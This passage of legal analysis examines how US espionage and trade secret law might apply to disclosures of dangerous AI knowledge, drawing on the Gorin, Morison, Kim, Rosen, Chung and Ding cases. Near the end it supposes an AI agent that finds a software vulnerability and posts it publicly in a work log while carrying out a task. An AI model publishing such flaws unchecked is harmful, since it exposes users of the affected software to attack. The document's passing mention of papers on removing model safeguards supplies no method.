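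Under these rulings the government can end the secrecy by publishing the information itself, and Kedian points out that declassifying a document suggests it no longer needs protection. A leak does not automatically have the same effect. An official who privately confirms a leaked story may be revealing for the first time that the story is true. None of these decisions resolves what happens when a leak has spread so far that everyone interested already has an accurate copy.

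This has already happened with model weights. In March 2023 someone posted a link to the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been supplying only to approved researchers, and copies spread quickly. If the holder's continuing efforts at secrecy were decisive, the weights would have counted as closely held even while thousands of people were running them. The reasoning in Squillacote's case gives little support to that result. Official confirmation of a leaked estimate of an army's strength adds something because the estimate may be a forgery. Anyone who downloads a model can test whether it works, so confirmation that it is genuine adds much less.

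Training methods are more like the official estimate, because most outsiders cannot tell which of the many published ideas the leading companies use. An engineer who says that her employer's best model depends on a particular published paper tells a competitor where to spend its money, even though the method was already public. A jury following Squillacote's case could find that the engineer's remark was closely held information although the paper was not, and would have to decide how much the remark added to what specialists already suspected.

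### Why the government's ownership matters

In a 2006 ruling in the prosecution of the lobbyists Rosen and Weissman, Judge Ellis said the information must be a secret closely held by the United States government. Judges had little reason to describe the requirement differently, because the defendants before them had nearly always taken documents from the government or from a contractor holding them on its behalf.

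The classification system has the same limit. President Obama issued Executive Order 13526 in 2009, and Kedian described it in 2022 as the most recent order on the subject. It lets officials classify information only if the information was produced by or for the government, or if the government owns or controls it. The order covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security, but excludes basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. "Control" means the originating agency's power to regulate who sees the information. An official who learns that a private laboratory has discovered a dangerous training method therefore cannot classify the discovery just by marking a description of it as classified.

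The government can bring knowledge under the order by paying for it. If an agency commissions a model for military use, the contract can make the results government information from the start. Government contractors, licensees and grant recipients must also protect anything they originate that they believe needs classification, and send it to an agency for a decision. None of this applies to a company that trains a model with its own money and sells access to the public.

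Whether a test result can be classified may depend on who ran the test. Suppose a government institute and a company separately measure how well the same model can break into computer networks, and both get the same score. Officials could classify the institute's score if its release would damage national security, because the government produced it, but the company would normally be free to publish its own. An institute employee who disclosed the score might go to prison even if the company had already published the same number, although the earlier publication would give the employee a good defence.

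A government request for secrecy might change the legal position. Hand stressed that no authority had "ordered, or indeed suggested" that manufacturers withhold anything. If an agency had asked an AI company to keep a method secret, prosecutors could argue that the government was guarding the information through the company. The argument has some force if the company agreed, since the government would at least know what it was protecting. It is much weaker if the company refused, because accepting it would let an official's letter turn private research into a government secret without statutory authority.

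### Boeing's documents and the Chung case

One appeals court has treated unclassified material held by a company as national defence information, though only for sentencing. Dongfan Chung, a naturalised citizen born in China, spent most of his career at Boeing and at Rockwell, whose space division Boeing bought. He mainly analysed stresses on the front section of the space shuttle. In September 2006 federal agents found more than 300,000 pages of company documents at his home, covering the shuttle, the Delta IV rocket and several military aircraft. He had also been throwing documents away between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. Letters from the 1980s showed that Chinese aviation officials had asked for technical help and that Chung was willing to give it. He told the agents that he had planned to write a book.

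Prosecutors did not charge Chung under section 793. They relied mainly on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which punishes the theft of trade secrets, and on the law requiring agents of foreign governments to register. Judge Cormac Carney tried the case without a jury and convicted Chung of six counts of economic espionage, one for each document containing trade secrets. He also convicted Chung of conspiracy, acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents.

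National defence information came into the case at sentencing. Federal judges consult guidelines that assign each kind of offence a level, and a higher level means a longer recommended sentence. The guidelines had no entry for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so Carney had to use the closest one. Chung's lawyers proposed the entry for theft, which starts at level 6 and rises with the victim's financial loss. Carney chose the one for gathering national defence information, which starts at level 30. According to the Justice Department (2012), he said at the hearing that he could not "put a price tag" on national security. He sentenced Chung to 188 months in prison.

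On appeal, Chung argued that this entry in the guidelines applied only to classified information, or at least only to information that the government held. Graber (2011), in *United States v. Chung*, rejected both arguments for a unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. She reasoned that the guidelines distinguished only "top secret" information from everything else, so the lower category could include unclassified material. She also found it irrelevant that a government contractor held the information and the government did not, because Chung had still gathered nonpublic information about military aircraft and rockets, intending to help China.

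Her first point is open to doubt. The neighbouring guideline, on losing national defence information, has the same two categories. The commentary in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2011 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2011) describes that offence as generally involving the loss of classified information, so the Commission may have meant the lower category for documents marked Secret or Confidential.

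Chung's lawyer, John Cline, asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal in a petition described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info*. Cline wrote that none of the material was classified, that most of it was not secret in any sense and that nothing showed the government had closely held it. He also warned that the court's reasoning "logically extends" to section 793, because the guideline and the statute use parallel language. Prosecutors could then charge people outside government for passing on, or merely keeping, private unclassified material that was not public and had some bearing on defence. The government opposed the petition in November 2011, and the court denied it on 16 December.

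The denial left the panel's decision in place but did not adopt Cline's prediction. The court decided only which guideline a judge may borrow when sentencing an unregistered foreign agent who collected this kind of material. Graber said she did not think government possession was required to apply the guideline "by analogy". No prosecutor had to prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that Boeing's documents met the definition in section 793. The decision also concerned a contractor building aircraft and spacecraft for the government, so a court would have to extend it to cover a company with no defence work.

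Cline's warning was still reasonable. Graber supported her conclusion with espionage cases, including Gorin's, and a prosecutor using section 793 against an AI engineer could quote her discussion of them. A defence lawyer would answer that other courts had required the secret to be the government's, and that a sentencing analogy is a poor reason to broaden the definition of a crime.

Later courts do not appear to have used the decision in that way. Syfert's *United States v. Chung*, an entry on a legal research site, lists later cases that cite the decision, including several civil disputes in which judges drew on Graber's account of trade secrets. Prosecutors also cited that account in the case of Su Bin, who had worked with two Chinese military officers to steal data about the C-17, a military transport plane. The Justice Department's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position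 with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) calculated his sentence from the guideline for theft, using the cost of writing the stolen manuals, and recommended 57 months. Prosecutors did not need the broader argument to punish the theft of military data from a private company, though they had not necessarily abandoned it, since Su's offence was different from Chung's.

### The trade secret test and the Ding case

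Whether a private owner has kept information secret matters under the Economic Espionage Act, but not under section 793 as courts usually read it. Under the Act's definition, as Graber describes it, the prosecution must prove that the information was secret, that its owner took reasonable measures to keep it so, and that it had economic value because it was secret.

Boeing's security measures were ordinary. Guards checked employees' identification, and the company could search their bags and cars. It also trained employees not to share documents and had them sign confidentiality agreements. It had not locked up any of the four disputed documents, and only two carried a proprietary marking. The Ninth Circuit found these measures sufficient. A leading AI company that restricts access to its code and model weights would easily meet the same standard, although a government worried about foreign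 intelligence services might consider its security far too weak.

Two of the Boeing documents were slide presentations about a new antenna for the shuttle. Boeing's engineers had presented similar material at a conference that competitors attended, but had left out the number of elements in the antenna. From that number, a competitor could work out how efficient the design was and that it needed no active cooling system. The slides therefore contained a trade secret even though much of their content was public. Similarly, AI companies often publish papers that describe a model's general design but omit the training data mixture or the settings that made the training work.

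When Graber wrote, the legal definition depended on whether "the public" knew the information or could readily find it out, and courts disagreed about whether "the public" meant everyone or only people in the trade. Congress amended the definition in 2016 to refer instead to people who could profit from the information. This matters for technical knowledge, because a method that every specialist knows is no longer secret in any useful sense, even if most citizens have never heard of it.

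A jury applied the test to AI in January 2026. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. From spring 2022 he copied internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

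The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes secrets about Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model. Prosecutors grouped the secrets into seven categories and, for each, charged one count of trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison, and one of economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen. Economic espionage also requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts after an eleven-day trial.

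On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven economic espionage convictions because the evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government was too weak, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A large part of the problem was that Ding had uploaded the files by April 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Chhabria wrote that even this later evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

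Ding's theft convictions stand, and he is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Prosecutors thus obtained convictions over private AI knowledge without having to show that it was classified, that the government had ever possessed it, or that it was dangerous. The trade secret test depends on what secrecy is worth to the owner. It would therefore protect a method that cuts Google's electricity bill, but might not protect a way of getting a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, because no honest competitor would buy it. The owner is also free to give the secret away. If Google had published the documents on its website the day before Ding copied them, he would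 not have stolen a trade secret, however much the documents helped China.

### When several people have the same secret

The requirement is clear for work that is already published. A scientist can teach a published training method to foreign students, translate the paper or combine it with others, however dangerous a jury might think the information is. The same reasoning covers someone who experiments with a public chatbot and discovers how to draw out a hidden ability, at least if nobody was guarding the method. Heine's information also came from sources open to anyone willing to make the effort. A law that kept the requirement would therefore leave some hazardous knowledge unrestricted, but people could usually check whether they were breaking it.

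The answer is much less clear when several laboratories find the same thing. In cryptography, for example, an IBM team designing a cipher for general use discovered a powerful method of attacking such ciphers in 1974, now called differential cryptanalysis. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the American government, already knew of the method and asked IBM to keep it secret. Around 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, independently discovered and published it. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained the earlier discovery in 1994.

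Until Biham and Shamir published the method, an IBM employee who described it would have been disclosing something that the company and the government both held closely. Biham and Shamir had taken nothing from either. Trade secret law deals with this easily, because its offences depend on taking the secret wrongfully. Under the 2016 amendments, independent derivation and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) are not improper ways to learn a secret. Two companies can even own the same trade secret, until one publishes it and ends the protection for both.

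AI companies often pursue similar ideas at the same time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the details of the training. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, each published an account of how they had trained models with comparable abilities, and DeepSeek also released its model's weights. Their methods may not have matched OpenAI's exactly, but an important part of the general approach was no longer secret. Staff also spread ideas when they move between companies, and California, where many of the companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

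It can be hard to establish that a discovery was independent. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which falls between stealing a document and discovering everything from scratch. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would have to disprove a plausible claim of independent discovery beyond reasonable doubt. Dated experiment records would help an honest laboratory, but a smaller group with poor records could come under suspicion because its result resembled someone else's secret.

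If Congress wrote a closely held requirement for AI and kept the condition that the government hold the secret, the law would cover military projects and government test results but miss most of the knowledge that worries people. If it instead protected whatever a company holds closely, the law would reach thieves and leakers, but not a company that chose to release a dangerous model or an outside researcher who published her own discovery, because both would be disclosing information they were entitled to disclose. The companies with the weakest security would also have the least legal protection, even if their models were the most dangerous.

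Congress could go further and require only that the information not be publicly known, regardless of who holds it. That would cover the company and the independent researcher, but also every new result in the field, since a discovery is not public until its author announces it. A doctoral student's draft on training small models more cheaply would meet the requirement as fully as the stolen weights of the world's most capable model, so the law would need another way to distinguish them.

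## Potential harm, intent and the objection that the words are too vague

A student's draft on low-cost training and the stolen weights of a leading model can be equally secret, so a law that treats them differently must rely on something besides secrecy. It could borrow two requirements from espionage law. Some courts require the prosecution to prove that the information could do harm, and all require scienter, meaning guilty knowledge or intent. Judges have also relied on these requirements to answer the objection that "relating to the national defense" is too vague to support a conviction. The first person charged with disclosing dangerous AI knowledge would raise the same objection.

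### The rule against vague criminal laws

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids. The rule is meant to give people fair notice of what is criminal and to protect them from arbitrary enforcement, since a law without a clear standard lets police, prosecutors and jurors choose whom to punish. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law because it allowed arbitrary enforcement. The law required people whom the police stopped while loitering to produce "credible and reliable" identification, and each officer could decide what that meant.

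The best-known early law to fail for vagueness dates from 1919, when prices were rising fast and Congress made it a crime to wilfully charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. Prosecutors in St Louis charged the L. Cohen Grocery Company with selling fifty pounds of sugar for $10.07. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court held that the law forbade no specific act and in effect punished whatever a jury later thought unfair to the public. A grocer setting his prices could not know whether jurors would compare them with his costs, his competitors' prices or the pre-war price.

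*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the modern counterpart. Federal law set a minimum of fifteen years in prison for a person who possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a sawn-off shotgun. The Court's precedents required judges to imagine the ordinary case of that crime, estimate its risk and decide whether the risk was serious enough, without considering how dangerous Johnson himself had been. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, held that the clause was void because it left unclear both how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough. The Court had tried to make sense of the clause in four earlier cases.

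Scalia also rejected the idea that a law cannot be too vague if some conduct clearly violates it. He pointed out that the Court had struck down the law in the grocer's case even though anyone would call charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar unreasonable. But he did not question the many laws under which jurors decide whether a defendant's actual conduct created a "substantial risk".

A ban on disclosing AI knowledge that "could cause serious harm" would fall between these two kinds of law. Jurors would have a real paper or file to examine, which Johnson's judges did not, but they would still have to imagine who might use it, with which model and for what purpose, and then decide how much risk was too much.

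### Why the phrase survived in Gorin's case

Gorin's lawyers relied on the sugar case. Justice Reed, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, agreed that the comparison would have mattered if Congress had only forbidden giving foreign powers anything a jury might connect with national defence. But the law also required that the accused intended, or had reason to believe, that the information was to be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. Reed wrote that this required bad faith, and that the penalties applied "only when scienter is established". He also thought that "national defense" had a well understood meaning, and he listed other loosely worded laws that the Court had upheld, including bans on lighting fires "near" a forest and on falsely selling meat as "kosher".

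This is a good answer to Gorin, who could hardly have doubted that he was buying the contents of naval intelligence files for the Soviet government. It is weaker as a general answer, because the sugar law also applied only to people who acted "willfully", as Reed's own footnote shows, and was still found too vague. A mental requirement can therefore save a vague law only if it concerns something that people can recognise. Gorin knew whether he was trying to help the Soviet Union, but the grocer, who knew that he was charging $10.07, could not know that the price was unreasonable.

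The justices disagreed about this in *Screws v. United States* (1945). A Georgia sheriff had beaten a prisoner to death, and prosecutors charged him with wilfully depriving the man of his constitutional rights. The statute did not list those rights, but Justice William Douglas, writing for four of the nine justices, thought it was clear enough if it required prosecutors to prove that the defendant meant to take away a specific, established right. Three dissenters replied that requiring wilfulness does not make an unclear definition any clearer. Their objection applies strongly to AI, because a researcher who sincerely disagreed with the prosecutor about what is dangerous would find "wilfully disclosing dangerous capability knowledge" no clearer than "dangerous capability knowledge".

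Gorin's case also concerned the spying offences. The leak offences in section 793(d) and (e) require less. For documents, the person need only act wilfully. For bare information, the person must also have reason to believe that it "could be used" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Judges in leak cases have therefore needed further ways to narrow the phrase, and they disagree about one of the most important of these.

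### Whether the prosecution must prove potential harm

Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent *Jane's Defence Weekly* three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction, after cutting the classification warnings from their borders. The trial judge told the jurors that the government had to prove disclosure would be "potentially damaging to the United States or might be useful to ...". Morison argued on appeal that the judge should have required actual damage. In 1988 the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument, partly because his own lawyers had questioned witnesses about "potential" damage. It approved the instruction as one of the limits that kept the statute from being too vague or too broad. *Court Eases Prosecutors' Burden of Proof in Leak Cases* (Aftergood, 2013) adds that President Clinton later pardoned Morison.

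The harm requirement gave Morison's lawyers something to contest. One of their witnesses testified that the Soviets had learned nothing new from the material. The jurors could have accepted this and acquitted him, but they convicted.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, D.C., refused in 2013 to impose the same requirement in the case of Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor charged with disclosing the contents of a Top Secret intelligence report to a Fox News reporter. In her opinion of 30 May, which Aftergood quotes, she declined to adopt Morison's definition "insofar as it requires the Government to show" potential damage to the country or usefulness to an enemy. The prosecution still had to prove that Kim acted wilfully and had reason to believe that the information could be used in a harmful way, but not that it actually could be.

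*Government's Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Reconsideration of the Court's Rulings* (2013) defends Judge Kollar-Kotelly's reasons for rejecting the Fourth Circuit's harm requirement. The Supreme Court had defined national defence broadly in *Gorin*, and a trial judge in Washington had to follow that court, not the Fourth Circuit. Kim's lawyers conceded that the word "enemy" did not match the statute, which speaks of any foreign nation. Judges within the Fourth Circuit had also disagreed about how much the requirement added to the prosecution's burden. Above all, Kollar-Kotelly feared that jurors would second-guess the official who had classified the report, and that Kim's trial would become a trial of that official.

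She took that last argument from a 1962 appeal by Irvin Scarbeck, an American diplomat who had given classified documents to Polish agents. Scarbeck was convicted under section 783 of title 50, which makes classification itself an element of the crime. When Congress has made an official's decision part of the offence, it makes sense to stop jurors from questioning that decision. Congress used a general phrase in section 793 instead, so one could as easily infer that it wanted jurors to judge the information for themselves.

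Kim's lawyers also argued from logic that it would be odd to require reason to believe that information could injure the country without also requiring that it really could. The U.S. government replied that the lawyers had confused the accused's state of mind with the nature of the information. The reply is coherent, but it has the strange result that a person could be guilty of disclosing harmless defence information if she had good reason to think it was harmful.

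AI researchers often misjudge danger in this way. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. An employee who leaked the weights in March would have had strong reason to believe they were dangerous, because OpenAI had said so publicly. Under Morison's test, jurors could have acquitted her if they thought the announcement was wrong. On Kollar-Kotelly's reading, if the weights related to national defence at all, the announcement would have helped to convict her even though it was mistaken.

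In a July 2013 report, the Attorney General wrote that leak cases "require proof of harm", which seemed to contradict the Justice Department's own prosecutors. Kim's lawyers cited the phrase, but the *Government’s Sur-Reply to Defendant’s Motion to Reconsider* (2013) dismissed it as a passing comment in a two-sentence section about agencies disciplining their own staff. On 8 October the court refused to reconsider, according to the Knight Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Kim* (2013). Kim pleaded guilty the following February, and FAS's *USA v. Stephen Kim* records a sentence of 13 months.

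Kim pleaded guilty, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and the disagreement remains. In 2022, Kedian still treated potential damage as part of the test and argued that this requirement, together with secrecy, is why the phrase has survived vagueness challenges. Neither Morison's case nor Kim's binds the federal courts in California, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

The argument for requiring proof of harm is stronger for AI than it was in Kim's case. Kollar-Kotelly had already rejected his vagueness challenge without relying on the harm requirement, because he was an experienced intelligence professional and the report was Top Secret. A university researcher would have neither that training nor a classification marking to warn her. If no official had classified her method, a jury considering its harm would hardly be second-guessing a classification decision. The judge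 or jury would then have to decide whether the method was dangerous.

### Wilfulness, and information carried in the head

Morison's judge told the jury that an act is wilful if it is done voluntarily and with "the specific intent to do something that the law forbids". The person must know that the disclosure is unlawful but need not want to hurt anyone. Morison claimed that he wanted the public to understand the growth of the Soviet navy. The judge struck out testimony that Morison was a patriot, because a good motive was no defence.

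The case of the lobbyists Rosen and Weissman tested this approach on people outside government. Officials had mostly given them information orally, without classification markings. Even a listener who is told "this is classified" cannot tell from that warning which sentences are secret or whether a vaguer version would be safe to repeat. The lobbyists argued that they could not have known what the law forbade.

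In August 2006 Judge Ellis rejected this argument but required extensive proof. To establish wilfulness, the government had to show that the defendants knew the information was closely held and potentially harmful, knew that the people they told were not entitled to it, and meant to disobey the law. Because the charges concerned information and not documents, he held that the government also had to prove bad faith, meaning a purpose to harm the United States or to aid a foreign government. An official who gave a reporter a secret document out of patriotism could still be guilty, while someone who passed on the same facts in conversation for the same reason would have a defence.

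Ellis found the distinction in the drafting history. A 1911 statute had punished communicating defence "knowledge". Congress dropped the word in 1917, apparently because it was adding an offence of keeping defence material and people cannot hand back what they remember. In 1950 it added "information" and attached the words about reason to believe. Ellis reasoned that Congress had borrowed those words from the provision in Gorin's case, where Reed had said they required bad faith.

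Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2009, saying that the ruling's extra intent requirement had made a conviction less likely and that a trial would inevitably reveal classified information.

The question returned to the same courthouse in 2012, before another judge who had reason to doubt the earlier ruling. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer charged with telling journalists about colleagues involved in interrogations, wanted government documents that might help show he had meant no harm. Judge Leonie Brinkema, in *Memorandum Opinion*, held that his motives were irrelevant because the statute required the prosecution to prove only that he had reason to believe the information could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. She noted that the Fourth Circuit, in an earlier appeal in Rosen's case, had worried that Ellis was adding a burden Congress had not imposed. Military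 courts had also refused to require a purpose to injure the country.

Kiriakou pleaded guilty to a different offence, revealing a covert officer's identity, so no appeal settled this disagreement either. The two rulings can be partly reconciled because, as Brinkema pointed out, Kiriakou, unlike the lobbyists, had trained in the classification system. She also quoted a 1949 congressional report, which explained that paragraph (d) did not require proof of intent because it dealt with people "in closer relationship to the Government which they seek to betray". An academic who discovers a training method has no such relationship, and resembles Rosen more than Kiriakou. But Brinkema based most of her reasoning on the words of the statute, which are the same for everyone.

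Distinguishing documents from information would produce odd results in AI. Suppose an engineer explains an unpublished training method in a talk and then emails her slides to the audience. Under Ellis's ruling, prosecutors would have to prove bad faith for the talk but not for the slides, although the audience learned the same thing from both. Someone who copied model weights onto a drive might have no more protection than someone who copied a code book, while a colleague who memorised the method for producing better weights would be much harder to convict.

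### Edgar and Schmidt's criticism, and the courts' reply

In 1973 two Columbia law professors, Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt, published a study of the espionage statutes. Newspapers had recently printed the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and it was unclear whether that was a crime. Edgar and Schmidt called paragraphs (d) and (e) the "most confusing and complex of all the federal espionage statutes". Read literally, the paragraphs made it a crime for an official to talk to a reporter, for the reporter to keep the notes, and for a retired official to draw on secrets in a memoir. They concluded from the congressional debates that Congress had not meant to punish people for disclosing defence information as part of public debate. They called the resulting uncertainty a "benign indeterminacy", which had lasted because governments rarely prosecuted and newspapers rarely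 printed the most sensitive secrets.

Morison relied on the same history. The Fourth Circuit answered that the text covers "whoever" discloses defence information to someone not entitled to it, and that a statute stays in force even if prosecutions under it are rare. It held that the trial judge's instructions had cured any vagueness, and that Morison, who had signed a secrecy agreement and cut the warnings off the material, could not complain that the law might be unclear to others. Ellis cited Edgar and Schmidt repeatedly and agreed that the drafting was careless in places, but he too thought that judges had fixed the problem.

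Two of the three judges on the Morison panel had reservations about the law. Judge Wilkinson, who agreed with the decision against Morison, admitted that limiting instructions "at some point can reconstruct a statute", and Judge Phillips urged Congress to replace the law. In 1986 Edgar and Schmidt still found the statutes "incomprehensible if read according to the conventions of legal analysis". According to *The vagueness of the Espionage Act* (The News Media & The Law, 2006), the charges against Rosen and Weissman revealed to reporters "just how unclear the standard is". Courts have continued to disagree with the critics. In December 2013 a judge in Washington rejected another vagueness challenge to paragraph (e) in *United States v. Hitselberger* (U.S. District Court, 2013).

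The courts' reply is convincing for people like Morison and Kim, who had clearances, training and marked documents. They may not have known exactly what "relating to the national defense" meant, but they knew the government had forbidden them to share those documents. The reply is much weaker for outsiders. Ellis upheld the law against two of them only by requiring so much proof of intent that the prosecution eventually dropped the case. Most people who produce AI capability knowledge are outsiders in this sense. The classification system does not cover them, so a new law could not rely on it to make clear what they are forbidden to share.

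### What "useful to an enemy" would exclude

The harm test works reasonably well for a satellite photograph, because witnesses can explain what a particular adversary would learn from it, but it would work less well for a general improvement in AI. If a researcher found a way to train language models with a fifth less computing power, a hostile state could use it to build better tools for sorting intercepted messages, and a hospital could use it to make a cheaper assistant for its doctors. The method would plainly be "useful to an enemy", but so are most advances in chip design, mathematics and education. A jury that took the phrase literally would find that almost any improvement in AI met the test.

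The statute's wording excludes even less than Morison's instruction. In Gorin's case, the defence argued that "advantage of any foreign nation" meant an advantage over the United States. Reed disagreed because such an advantage would already be an injury to the United States, so the word "advantage" would add nothing. He also saw no distinction between friendly and hostile countries, writing, "Unhappily the status of a foreign government may change". On this reading, a published method that helped Canadian hospitals would be to the advantage of a foreign nation, even if American hospitals benefited more.

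The test also ignores benefits. FAS raised this objection to Ellis's ruling with the example of a classified army report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The leaked report harmed the United States but also started a public debate about how the country treated prisoners. The reporters who published it could apparently have been prosecuted.

AI safety research can often both help and harm in the same way. A paper showing how to remove a model's safeguards may prompt developers to strengthen them, but attackers can read it as soon as developers can. Jurors following the instruction in Morison would have to consider the benefit to attackers, but they would not be told to weigh the benefit to developers against it. They might do so anyway, since nobody can make them explain an acquittal, but a researcher deciding whether to publish could not count on that.

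Judge Wilkinson read the instruction in Morison's case as confining prosecutions to disclosures "of serious consequence", but the jurors had heard nothing about seriousness. Congress could add the word "serious" to an AI offence, but that would exclude the hospital's assistant only if jurors had some way to tell a serious danger from a slight one.

### The researcher who publishes openly

Bad faith is easy to infer when a spy secretly passes information to one government. It is harder to infer when a researcher posts a paper online under her own name, usually to advance her field, her career or both. She may even publish because she fears the technology and wants others to take the danger seriously. On Ellis's reading, she would almost always be innocent, however dangerous the paper was. Bad intent is a good sign of disloyalty, but it doesn't reliably show whether knowledge is dangerous,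 because a hostile state can use a paper that was published with good intentions.

A legislator who was mainly worried about the knowledge would therefore prefer Brinkema's reading, under which prosecutors need to prove only that the researcher had reason to believe the information could be used harmfully. This would cover many more people, but careful researchers would be the most exposed. Some AI conferences and journals ask authors to discuss how others might misuse their work. A researcher who did so honestly would have given the prosecution its best evidence, while a colleague who never considered the question could say that nothing had alerted him to the risk. Companies that tested their models for dangerous abilities would similarly expose their employees to more legal risk than companies that did not.

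The requirement of wilfulness would protect both authors to some extent, because the prosecution would have to prove they knew that publication was unlawful. Without a classification marking, the simplest way to prove this would be to show that they had been warned. If an agency wrote to the researcher to say that her method was covered by the law, and she then published it, she could not easily claim ignorance. But the letter would give notice only to her. It would also in effect move the decision from the jury to the agency, since few researchers who received such a letter would publish to test whether a jury agreed.

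### When an AI system makes the discovery

The intent requirement assumes that a person who discloses information has some idea of what it is. That is less certain when an AI system produced the information. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make networking software run faster. The agent finds a flaw that would let an attacker take control of any machine running the software, mentions it on page 60 of a log, and posts the log to a public site because the programmer has told it to share its work. Anyone can now read about the flaw, though no human knew of it when the log went online.

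Under Ellis's account of wilfulness, the programmer is not guilty, because he did not know he was disclosing anything harmful. The statute punishes persons, not AI systems, and a prosecutor could not treat the software's output as its user's thoughts. Even Brinkema's lower standard would be hard to apply. A warning on page 60 gives the programmer no reason to believe that the flaw is dangerous unless he could be expected to read that far, and a person who runs dozens of agents at once cannot read everything they write.

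The doctrine of wilful blindness gives judges a partial answer. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A programmer who told his agent to hide all security warnings might meet that test, but simply not looking would not be enough, because the Court required more than recklessness or negligence.

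The Espionage Act's gross negligence offence, in paragraph (f), covers only people entrusted with defence information. Congress could extend that idea to anyone who runs a powerful AI system without checking what it publishes. The offence would then punish poor supervision of a machine, even by people acting in good faith. When Reed upheld the phrase in 1941, he relied on the law punishing only those who acted in bad faith.

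AI systems can also give too many warnings. If a model attached the same caution to every answer about chemistry, a user would learn to ignore it, and it would prove little about what he believed. An explanation of how someone could misuse a particular result would be much better evidence, if the prosecution could show that he had read it.

### Measuring the harm

Supporters of a jury test could reply that experiments can measure some of the harm from AI, whereas nobody can rerun a war to see how much a leaked naval report helped the other side. Experimenters can give a model to one group of people, withhold it from another, and compare what each group manages to do. Researchers call the difference uplift. Cheaper dangerous-capability evaluations test the model on its own, by asking it questions or having it attack a simulated computer network, and record how often it succeeds.

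In the summer of 2025, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though chance could plausibly explain the gap. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

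This experiment would be useful evidence at a trial. It would give jurors an estimate, and its uncertainty, from people doing real laboratory work instead of two experts' opposing opinions. A range that runs from making people less successful to more than doubling their chances would not prove uplift beyond reasonable doubt. It also would not prove that the models were safe, especially when used by trained biologists, whom the experiment did not study. The experiment tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger models now exist, so it would be weak evidence about a model leaked in late 2026.

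The larger problem is that the figure applies to whole models, while a prosecution might concern one piece of knowledge. The usefulness of an evaluation would depend on what the defendant disclosed.

Testers could run the stolen weights and compare them with the best model that anyone could already download. The difference would be a fair measure of what the theft added, at least on the tasks they chose.

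Methods of drawing out a model's abilities would also be fairly easy to test. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 hacking problems when asked in the ordinary way and 60 when the user applies the defendant's method. The prosecution would say the method added 50. If the model could already solve 55 with a published method, the defence would say the defendant's method added 5. The defence would have the better argument, because jurors need to know what the disclosure changed. Both figures would apply only to that model.

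A training algorithm would be much harder to assess. Testing it directly would mean training two large models, one with the algorithm and one without, which would cost more than any court could order anyone to pay. Tests on small models would be cheaper but less reliable. Even a reliable test would only measure the saving in computing power, which is not in itself a harm. To show harm, an expert would also have to say who would use the saving and for what.

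If a model had discovered a flaw in a program, the model's test scores would be almost irrelevant. Jurors would want to know how many computers ran the program, whether its maker could fix the flaw, and how soon. Security experts already answer these questions without measuring uplift.

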